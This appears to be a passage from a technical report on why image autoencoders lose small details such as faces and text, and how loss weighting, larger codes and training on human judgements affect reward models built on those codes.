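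The team next collects ordinary comparisons of pictures that contain small faces and trains three reward models on them. On new pairs, the results might be:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes | 68% |
| Codes and crops from reconstructions | 69% |
| Codes and crops from originals | 71% |

One point of the three-point gain comes from making the code easier to read. The other two seem to come from lost detail, which is consistent with the weaker preference between the reconstructions.

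The number of test pairs needed depends on how often exactly one of two models is right. If this share is d and the gain in accuracy is g,

n ≈ 10.5 × d / g²

If d is 12 percent, the team needs about 1,400 new pairs to detect the full three-point gain, about 3,150 to detect the two-point difference between the kinds of crop, and about 12,600 to detect a one-point difference. The team should also train each model several times, because random variation in training could change the accuracy by a similar amount.

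### Which test to run first

The best first test for an autoencoder is to reconstruct the pictures and ask people to choose again, because this requires no new model and directly measures whether their choices change. If they do, the team can ask judges what looks different and make edited pairs for the features they mention. Probes can then help show whether the code lacks those features or the reward model fails to use them. Training with crops takes more data, so it makes sense once the team suspects a particular feature and wants to know how much it affects ordinary choices. The open-ended search comes last because it is the hardest to interpret, but it is worth running even if the other tests find nothing.

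| Order | Test | What it can leave undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconstruct and ask again | Losses that the chosen pairs don't involve, or that a correlated feature hides |
| 2 | Edited pairs | Features that nobody thought to edit |
| 3 | Probes | Unnamed features, and information in a form the probe can't read |
| 4 | Raw crops | Rare features, and details that the crop network also misses |
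| 5 | Search for matching codes | Losses that the search doesn't reach or its second model can't detect |

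## Changing the reconstruction loss and the size of the code

If an autoencoder drops faces because they add too little to its loss, designers can change the loss to give faces more weight. They can also enlarge the code to make room for features that add little to the loss. Neither change requires human preference comparisons, so both can be made in the usual training order, in which the encoder is trained before those comparisons are used.

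### Weighting the pixels

The simplest change multiplies each pixel's squared error by a weight:

loss = average over pixels of w × (copy − image)²

where w is 1 for most pixels and larger for pixels in a face. The 24-pixel face covers 576 of the street picture's 262,144 pixels. To count as much as all the others together, its pixels need a weight of 261,568 / 576, or about 450.

Under the weighted loss, smearing the face adds 0.02 to the loss instead of 0.000044. Making half the picture 1 percent too bright adds slightly more than the smear under the ordinary loss, but half the picture would have to be 20 percent too bright to match the smear under the weighted loss. An autoencoder with a short code would therefore tolerate obvious errors in the sky and the buildings to get one face right.

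A much smaller weight may be enough. In the example with brightness, colour balance and a face, the weight multiplies the face's variance of 0.1. A weight just over 10 would make the face's weighted variance larger than that of colour balance, so a two-number code would include the face. In a VAE with a water level of 0.2, a weight just over 2 would raise the face's weighted variance above that level. Nobody knows these variances for real photographs, so designers have to find the weight by trial.

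In principle, the best loss for a reward model would weight each direction's reconstruction error by its squared utility weight. A direction's effect on preference depends on its squared utility weight times its variance, so the autoencoder would then rank directions in the same order as preference does. The weights would be 0.01 for brightness, 0.09 for colour balance and 9 for the face. But designers don't have the utility weights when they train the encoder, because they are supposed to learn them from the comparisons.

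Pixel weights also do not change the definition of an error. The eyes and mouth fill only a small part of a face, so an accurate skin tone can still reduce the loss more than accurate eyes do.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

A perceptual loss changes what counts as an error. The standard one is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The training program passes the image and its copy through a trained network, usually an image classifier called VGG, and records the features at several layers. At each position it scales both sets of features to a standard length, subtracts one from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight for that feature, and squares the result. It averages these values over all the positions in a layer and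 adds up the layers:

LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (F(copy) − F(image))‖²

where F stands for the features and ⊙ means multiplying them one by one by their weights w.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the weights to 303,000 human judgements. For each one, a person saw an image patch with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. The resulting distances matched people's choices far better than PSNR did, and features from networks trained without labels also worked well. However, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) points out that how well a network names objects can be negatively correlated with how well it works as a perceptual loss.

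LPIPS can penalize a smear more than a faint change in brightness, but a small face still has little influence on the loss because LPIPS averages over positions. At a layer where a 512-by-512 picture is reduced to a 32-by-32 grid, the 24-pixel face covers about two of the 1,024 positions, the same 0.22 percent as before. Wu and colleagues likewise say in TokBench that small faces and text have relatively little influence on measures of this kind.

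LPIPS is also based on judgements of similarity rather than preference. Raters compared two patches with an original, but were not asked how much the difference would matter in a whole street scene.

### Realistic detail that may be false

An adversarial loss, which rewards copies that a second network mistakes for real images, enters the total with a weight λ:

loss = reconstruction loss + λ × adversarial loss

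This makes the copies sharper than the grey averages that squared error produces, but less accurate. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) proves more generally that keeping the statistics of the copies close to those of real images requires either more error or a longer code. According to *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021), the error can grow excessively when λ is large.

How much invented detail people want depends on the picture. People rarely check individual blades of grass, so a plausible lawn can look better than a blurred but more accurate one, whereas an invented word on a sign is an error. *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression* (2024) describes a system that uses the original picture to predict how much invented detail people will prefer, then weights the adversarial loss by that prediction.

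Invented detail doesn't help a reward model that reads the code. Adversarial training also isn't essential for sharp reconstructions. Qwen dropped it from Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 after finding that pixel error and LPIPS were sufficient given enough data and training time.

### Losses aimed at faces and text

The loss can also compare faces using a face-recognition network, as Gafni, Polyak and colleagues (2022) did in *Make-A-Scene*, a text-to-image system from Meta. When training its autoencoder, they cropped the faces from each image and its reconstruction, passed both sets of crops through the network, and added the difference between their features to the loss. Each face had its own term, so the error on a small face wasn't averaged with the error on the rest of the scene.

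They then trained a generator on the new codes and compared its pictures with those of a version without the face loss. Five evaluators judged each of 500 pairs, and the majority preferred the image quality of the face-aware version in 63.6 percent of them. The Fréchet distance to real images fell from 19.16 to 14.45. Because people did the judging, the comparison is useful evidence that better faces in the code can lead to pictures people prefer.

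In *OCR-VQGAN*, Rodriguez, Vazquez and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to lettering in diagrams from research papers. They added a loss based on the features of CRAFT, a network that locates individual characters. On new diagrams, the difference in CRAFT's features between originals and copies fell from 1.18 to 0.42. They trained the autoencoder to reduce this difference, so the drop doesn't show how many more words became readable. But LPIPS also fell, from 0.15 to 0.07. It fell to 0.10 even when they trained with the text loss in place of LPIPS, so the text loss was evidently the better general loss for diagrams too.

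The method recovered text only when the text was large enough. The autoencoder also made photographs look more like diagrams, smoothing textures and emphasising lettering. Training only on diagrams probably caused much of this, since the version without the text loss had an even larger Fréchet distance on the same photographs.

Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of loss in *InsightTok*, a discrete autoencoder they developed before RoAR-VAE. They ran detectors over the training images to find text and faces, then cropped the same regions from each image and its copy. A text-recognition network compared the words, and a face-recognition network compared the faces after the program lined up the eyes, nose and mouth. These steps slowed training by only about 2 percent.

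Using a smaller version of the autoencoder, they tested each loss separately on TokBench:

| Extra loss | Text read correctly | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 0.27 |
| Text | 41.4% | 0.27 |
| Faces | 23.5% | 0.37 |
| Both | 40.6% | 0.35 |

The text loss improved only text, and the face loss only faces. The gain on text is more convincing because it was measured with a different text-recognition network from the one used in training. The face loss and the face score use closely related face-recognition networks, so part of the gain on faces may reflect features that affect such networks' outputs more than people's judgements.

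InsightTok also provides good evidence that a targeted loss can change the code. When Yue and colleagues froze the encoder and trained just the decoder with the new losses, text accuracy rose only from 23.5 to 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement therefore required the encoder to store more information about text, which a reward model could then use.

Without the extra losses, the full-sized version preserved 30.9 percent of text. Adding them with every detected region counted equally raised text accuracy to 55.2 percent, but lowered PSNR on ordinary photos by 1.24 decibels, or about a third more squared error. Yue and colleagues then weighted each region by its share of the picture's area. Text accuracy was nearly as high, at 53.1 percent, and PSNR recovered almost completely, but the gain in face similarity shrank from 0.13 to 0.07.

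Weighting by area brings back the disadvantage that small features have under squared error. Most of the gain in text remained anyway, which suggests that changing what counted as an error mattered more than giving text extra weight. Small features still did poorly. Only 16.4 percent of small text was readable, compared with 2.3 percent for the best earlier autoencoder with the same code size, and small faces had a similarity of 0.16, compared with 0.12.

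Applying OCR-VQGAN's loss to the same smaller autoencoder raised text accuracy to only 28.2 percent. Yue and colleagues think this loss helped less because it compares whole images instead of cropped words. The detectors didn't have to find everything. Accuracy reached 30.1 percent even with 90 percent of the detected regions left out of training.

### Ignoring everything except the task

A more extreme weighted loss sets the weight of irrelevant pixels to zero. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, using DreamerV3 on robot tasks with videos of driving cars in the background. The encoder still received the whole image, but the decoder had to reproduce a copy with everything blacked out except the robot and the relevant objects.

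With exact masks from the simulator, the method did about as well on most tasks as plain DreamerV3 did without a distracting background. It also had a clear advantage on tasks with small objects, such as pressing the button on a coffee machine, because background traffic no longer took up space in the code that the button needed.

Exact masks are rarely available outside a simulator, so Kim and colleagues also had a segmentation network estimate them from a single labelled example. This failed on the easy version of Reacher because one example wasn't enough for the network to outline the small arm and target accurately. A missed target gets no weight in the loss, which is worse than the small weight it gets under ordinary reconstruction. The error can even be harmful if the decoder learns to paint black over the target.

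They reduced the damage by training a second predictor of the mask and ignoring the error wherever this predictor marked a pixel as relevant but the segmentation network didn't. On Reacher, this raised the average score from 415 to 597 out of 1,000. The number of labelled examples also matters, and they used ten for the small objects in the coffee-machine tasks.

A correct mask can also leave out something useful. In the running-cheetah task, Kim and colleagues first marked only the cheetah's body as relevant. When they added the ground to the mask, which Okada and Taniguchi's contrastive encoder had discarded, the robot learned faster and performed better.

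### Making the code larger

A larger code helps preserve features that nobody has singled out. An autoencoder with compression factor f and C numbers at each position stores C / f² numbers per pixel. The table shows roughly how many numbers the autoencoder stores for the 24-pixel face, which has 1,728 pixel values.

| Autoencoder | Compression factor | Numbers per position | Numbers for the face |
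|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 8 | 4 | 36 |
| FLUX.1 | 8 | 16 | 144 |
| RoAR-VAE | 8 | 32 | 288 |
| Qwen, smaller code | 16 | 64 | 144 |
| Qwen, larger code | 16 | 128 | 288 |
| DC-AE | 32 | 32 | 18 |

Doubling the picture's width and height in pixels quadruples these numbers, if the extra pixels contain real detail. At a compression factor of 32, the face is smaller than one block, so the numbers that encode it must also encode the background.

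Designers prefer coarse grids because they reduce the generator's computation. The generator's attention layers compare every position with every other, so their computation grows with the square of the number of positions. Going from a factor of 8 to 16 cuts that computation to a sixteenth. Extra numbers at each position add almost no computation by comparison, because the generator's first layer converts them to a fixed width. Qwen therefore used coarse grids with many numbers per position.

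Qwen also added a shortcut that rearranges the original pixels into the shape of the code and bypasses the encoder's shrinking layers, which tend to lose fine detail. In a test with otherwise similar networks, this made training converge much faster. The team removed the VAE's information penalty because it limited what the code could hold. Training on artificial pages of text with plain backgrounds didn't transfer well to real images, so the team also trained on text printed over photographs.

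Enlarging the codebook of a discrete autoencoder adds little capacity. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 entries adds only two bits per position. In InsightTok, this change raised text accuracy from 30.9 to 35.5 percent without the targeted losses, while adding those losses and keeping the smaller codebook raised it to 53.1 percent. *Scalable Image Tokenization with Index Backpropagation Quantization* (2024) reports that faces improved with a codebook of 262,144 entries and recommends adding face images to the training data to improve them further.

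### Why generators struggle with richer codes

A generator has to learn how all the numbers in a code vary together, including those that describe fine, unpredictable detail. Qwen tested this by training the same kind of generator on each autoencoder's codes. Increasing the code of Qwen's own autoencoder from 64 to 128 numbers per position made the copies more accurate but raised the Fréchet distance between generated and real images from 9.5 to 10.3. At a compression factor of 32, increasing the code from 128 to 192 numbers raised the distance from 15.1 to 18.3.

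How easily a code can be learned depends on more than its size. With 64 numbers per position and a compression factor of 16, the distance was 5.3 for VTP, 9.5 for Qwen's code and 33.5 for Step-Video. Qwen's code was therefore far easier to learn than Step-Video's, and it preserved text at least as well. The Qwen team attributes this to an extra loss that pulls the codes towards the features of DINOv2. The loss is strict early in training and is relaxed later to allow more accurate reconstruction.

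Yue and colleagues took a different approach in RoAR-VAE. During training they mix the code z with random noise ε:

noisy code = (1 − t) z + t ε

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. One extra network has to predict DINOv2's features from the noisy code, and another has to reconstruct the original picture from it. If a direction in the code has variance ν, its signal-to-noise ratio is (1 − t)² ν / t², so strong directions survive noise that drowns weak ones. The encoder is therefore rewarded for putting useful information in strong directions, which diffusion generators also tend to learn first.

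With the code size unchanged, these two losses raised the generator's average score on three tests of how well images match their prompts from 50.5 to 63.9. Without the noise, the same losses raised it to only 58.5. Accurate copying and easy generation therefore conflict less than they appeared to in VA-VAE and VTP, which made generation easier but left text unreadable.

The effect on a small face is less clear. The targets are still whole pictures and general-purpose features, so the strong directions probably describe mostly large structures, and weaker ones describe the face. A reward model that reads the clean code could still detect the face, but one that scores half-finished, noisy codes might not.

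A team can avoid the trade-off by giving the reward model its own encoder, since a reward model never has to generate a code. But the team would then have to decode each generated picture to pixels and encode it again, losing the saving in computation that made latent codes attractive. A longer code also makes it easier for the reward model to overfit when there are few preference comparisons to train on.

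### Features that nobody listed

Targeted losses work only for features that someone has thought of. Hands accounted for nearly half the defects that annotators marked in Shen and colleagues' study, but InsightTok has no loss for hands. Gafni and colleagues compressed maps that label each part of a scene, and found that eyes, noses and lips often vanished from the reconstructions because they covered so few pixels. They gave extra weight to the parts of the face, but not to every rare category, as a standard remedy would, because they didn't want to emphasise things like fruit or a toothbrush. That choice is reasonable for portraits, but not for a prompt that asks for someone brushing their teeth.

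Some lists can't be completed even in principle. Kim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which any obstacle is relevant but nobody can name them all beforehand. Enlarging the code doesn't require a list, but features still enter it roughly in order of their effect on the training loss, from largest to smallest.

A more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a better reward model. A face-recognition loss trains the encoder to preserve a face's identity, but not necessarily its condition, and a reward model may still not use the information in the code. None of these projects fitted reward models to human comparisons with and without the new loss or the larger code. Running the raw-crop test before and after such a change would be a good way to find out whether it helped.

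## Training the encoder on human judgements

Designers can use human judgements to train the encoder as well as the reward model, instead of listing the features to protect. The smallest change is to add a preference term to the autoencoder's loss. Designers can also fine-tune a pretrained backbone on preference comparisons, or on human judgements from a separate task, such as deciding which images look alike.

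### Adding a preference term

The combined loss is

loss = average ‖copy − image‖² + γ × average of −log P(winner preferred to loser)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from scores that a small reward model gives to the codes. The encoder, decoder and reward model train together, and γ sets how much the comparisons count. Balestriero and LeCun's loss for object recognition has the same form, with class labels in place of choices.

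The example with brightness, colour balance and a face shows what γ does. To simplify the calculation, replace the Bradley-Terry term with the utility variance that the code leaves out. (For small utility gaps, the Bradley-Terry loss rises by about a quarter of that variance, so the real γ would have to be about four times as large.) Dropping a direction with variance v and utility weight w then costs

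v × (1 + γw²)

With γ = 0, dropping the face costs 0.1 and dropping colour balance costs 1. The costs are equal at γ = 1.11, so a two-number code that had to keep or drop each direction whole would switch to the face there. But an encoder can also store a mixture of the two, so the face enters gradually:

| γ | Colour balance kept | Face kept | Pixel variance kept | Utility variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
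| 0 | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 98.4% | 35% |
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 92.2% | 96% |

At γ = 1 the code keeps less than half of the face's variance but 74 percent of the utility variance, because it stores the combination of face and colour that people care about. A VAE with a spare number can encode the face at a much smaller γ, because the face doesn't have to displace anything. At a water level of 0.2, the face enters the code once γ exceeds about 0.11.

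### Why a few hundred comparisons may not be enough

These figures assume unlimited comparisons. Suppose a team has 300 ordinary pairs and the face determines the preference in 2 percent of them. Only six comparisons then contain clear evidence about faces. Guessing on those six adds 0.014 to the average Bradley-Terry loss, so with a small γ, the encoder would leave out the face.

A large γ makes overfitting likely. Some weighted sum of the 786,432 pixel values will almost certainly fit all 300 choices, even if people chose at random, and the encoder can reduce the preference term to nearly zero by storing that sum. Designers therefore need to choose γ using comparisons held out of training. Pairs that differ only in the face would also help, since all 300 choices would then be about faces.

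Brown and colleagues learned better Atari representations when they added rankings to label-free training. But including a reward term in training doesn't guarantee success, since Dreamer did so and still failed on the hard version of Reacher.

### A preference-related term for text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) adds a third term to the loss of a VAE that works on text rather than images. The VAE takes the embedding of a chatbot response, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and compresses it into a code of 16 numbers. The added term lowers the loss as the codes of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair move further apart.

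They used the VAE to expand a training set of 1,000 human comparisons. They added noise to the codes, decoded them into new embeddings, and trained a reward model on the original and artificial pairs. They then used this model to pick the best of 16 responses and scored its picks with a separate, stronger reward model. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 1.43 with the original data to 2.20 with eight times as much data. The best method that generated new text instead of embeddings reached 1.93.

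A weight of 0.1 on the separation term improved results, but weights of 0.5 and 1.0 made them worse. Tao and colleagues suspect that strong separation makes the artificial pairs so easy that the reward model learns little from them.

Another apparent weakness in the formula is that the distance between two codes is the same whichever response won, so the term doesn't use people's choice between the responses. Any difference within a pair can satisfy it, including one that people don't care about, whereas a Bradley-Terry term requires a score that ranks the winners higher across all the pairs. The reward model was also given decoded embeddings instead of the 16-number code, so the experiment doesn't show that the code alone would predict preferences well.

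*VRM* (2026), another method for text, keeps a VAE's information penalty but replaces the reconstruction term with the probability of the human choice. Training therefore favours keeping information in the code only if it helps predict choices.

### Teaching a robot what its user cares about

Fine-tuning a backbone on human comparisons can make it more accurate, as it did for DiT-Reward, but usually requires a great many comparisons. A robot's owner might be willing to answer only a few dozen questions. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed using all of those answers to train the encoder, with no separate reward network to fit.

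In their method, RAPL, a person ranks three videos of a robot. Call the best one A, the next B and the worst C. The encoder should place B closer to A than C is, and training maximises the probability

P(B is closer to A) = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))]

where d is the distance between two videos. If B is at a distance of 1 and C at 2, the probability is 73 percent. To measure d, the program encodes every frame and uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to those of the other.

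The same matching supplies the reward. The program compares the robot's video with a demonstration of good behaviour, and each frame earns more reward the closer it is to the frames it matches:

reward at time t = − Σ (difference between frame t and demonstration frame s) × (share of the match between them)

where the sum runs over the demonstration's frames s.

The experiments used a simulated person who ranked 150 sets of three videos by the task's true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. In a cluttered version with added cubes and distracting colours, the simulated person wanted the arm to move only the rectangular blocks. The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

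| Source of the reward | Grouping | Cluttered grouping |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Reward model trained directly on the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Masked autoencoder, with matching | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Masked autoencoder further trained on task images, with matching | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet classifier, with matching | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Robots trained with RAPL's reward succeeded at the grouping task about 70 percent of the time, about as often as robots trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives got far above 10 percent. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45 percent. Heatmaps showed that the directly trained reward model responded to irrelevant areas such as the background, while RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal.

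The masked autoencoder, which was trained to reconstruct pixels, did no better than the ImageNet classifier, so its failure is little evidence against reconstruction in particular. RAPL started from that same classifier and retrained only its last layer, so the frozen layers must already have contained the necessary information. Training on the rankings determined which parts of that information the last layer used. RAPL couldn't have recovered an object that the frozen layers had discarded. The comparison with direct reward learning is also not entirely even, because RAPL's reward had ten expert demonstrations to match against.

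Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, tried the method with real people and a real robot arm. The user wanted it to lift a cup by the handle, pick up a bag of chips by its edges, and hold a fork by the handle while placing it gently in a bowl. For each task, the user ranked just 20 examples. The tuned encoder then produced 200 artificial rankings, which the team used to adjust the robot's policy. The user judged the robot's behaviour in 15 new arrangements of each task:

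| Training | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each score is the share of attempts that were acceptable. With 15 attempts per task, a difference of 0.1 is one or two attempts, so RAPL and the reward model trained on 100 human rankings perform about equally well overall. RAPL's advantage over the reward model trained on the same 20 rankings is much larger and appears in all three tasks. Tian and colleagues say that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day, so needing fewer rankings is a practical advantage.

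### Teaching an encoder which images look alike

An encoder can also be trained on judgements of similarity, which people can give without saying which image they prefer. SIRL used such judgements to learn a representation of robot movements. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) did the same for images on a larger scale. The team generated 100,000 sets of three images, each from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People saw one image as a reference and chose which of the other two was more like it. The team dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, and kept 20,019 sets with at least six unanimous votes.

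DreamSim tuned a combination of three encoders, CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, on sets of three images in which people had chosen which of two images was more similar to a reference. The tuning moved the chosen image closer to the reference than the other image by a small margin. Before tuning, the combination agreed with people on 90.8 percent of sets it had not seen. Training a small network on top of the frozen encoders raised this to 93.4 percent, and adjusting the encoders themselves raised it to 96.2 percent. The original encoders already captured most of the information needed to match people's choices, but adjusting them improved agreement more than adding a network did.

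Similarity tuning can also help with other tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned several encoders on the DreamSim data. The tuned encoders counted objects better in 35 of 36 comparisons. Tuning also raised how often the three-encoder combination found the right item of clothing in a catalogue on its first try, from 13.5 to 23.4 percent, and it usually improved performance at outlining objects and estimating depth.

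Training on human judgements made the encoders worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this is because images that look alike can belong to different categories. Training on judgements about broad concepts, such as which of an aeroplane, an elephant and a football is the odd one out, made counting and clothing search worse, while training on judgements about small patches with blur or noise barely affected either. Too much tuning could do harm even with the DreamSim data.

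*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) found that tuning encoders on the meaning of images had very little effect on how well they matched people's judgements of small patches. So an encoder that agrees better with people about animals and furniture won't necessarily agree better with them about faces 24 pixels across.

### Similarity is not preference

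Similarity training could even make the problem with the street picture worse. Suppose the reference has an intact face, one alternative is identical except that the face is smeared, and the other shows a different street. People will say the smeared version is more similar to the reference. If its code isn't already closer by the required margin, training pulls it towards the reference's code, although people strongly prefer the picture with the intact face.

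It would be better to ask people to compare pictures that differ only in small details, or to ask which picture is better instead of which are more alike. RAPL asks which is better, but its code then reflects one person's idea of good behaviour, unlike SIRL's shared code.

### Different people notice different things

DreamSim's agreement rate is high partly because Fu and colleagues discarded about 80 percent of the sets they generated. People disagree much more about many real preferences. In *TASTE* (2026), designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, and a single designer's choices matched the rest of the panel's 74.1 percent of the time. The best reward model listed, built on a frozen backbone, reached 61.1 percent, so disagreement among designers explains only part of its errors. It is also unclear from their disagreement whether the designers noticed different features or valued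 the same features differently.

If half the users like film grain as much as the other half dislike it, their choices cancel out in a shared reward model, and the preference term does not train the encoder to keep grain. Fitting a separate reward model for each group avoids this. A feature's priority then depends on the average of its squared weights across the groups' models, which is positive whether people like or dislike the feature.

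Dividing comparisons among separate reward models leaves fewer for each. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) pools the answers of similar users and fits one reward model per group. Unlike RAPL, it trains the encoder without the preference labels, because a few noisy labels could distort the encoder. Leaving the labels out is safer if the encoder already keeps the features people care about.

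What people care about also changes with the task. The same user may care about a laptop when the robot carries coffee but not when it carries a book. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets users correct a robot's list of features in words. After a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for an irrelevant bowl. In one set of tests, a system that could only add features got a perfect score when a feature was missing, but 0.59 out of 1 when an existing feature was too narrow. The method works in settings where a program can calculate each feature from known objects and positions. To use it with photographs, one would first need a detector for each feature.

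### Keeping what later comparisons may need

An encoder tuned to current choices can discard features that future users care about. In the three-direction example, raising γ to 2 makes the code much better for predicting preferences, but the code keeps only 24 percent of the variance in colour balance. If the team later needs a reward model for colour accuracy, the code will no longer contain enough information for one.

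Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, measured this kind of damage and found a way to limit it. They adjusted encoders using 4.7 million odd-one-out answers. With a simple adjustment to a CLIP encoder, only 12.2 percent of images kept the same nearest neighbour as before, and performance on later tasks fell. They then added a term that penalises changes in which images are close together:

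loss = (1 − α) × disagreement with people + α × change in local structure + a penalty on large adjustments

With this loss, 76.3 percent of images kept their nearest neighbour. Agreement with people was only slightly lower than with the simple adjustment, and the encoders became better at learning new categories from a few examples.

Designers can also keep the general encoder and give the reward model both the general and the tuned codes. Tuning then can't remove anything the general code contains, though the longer input makes overfitting easier. Keeping the general encoder also suits image generators that work on a VAE's codes, since they would need retraining if the VAE changed. Keeping the original pictures lets the team encode them again if needs change.

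Training on human judgements can't teach an encoder to keep a feature that people fail to notice. In a separate DreamSim test, participants saw each image for half a second and called 20.4 percent of the altered pairs identical. They might have found many of those differences with more time, but someone comparing hundreds of pictures may not spend that long on each. This is a good reason to keep some weight on reconstruction, since pixel error includes every visible difference.
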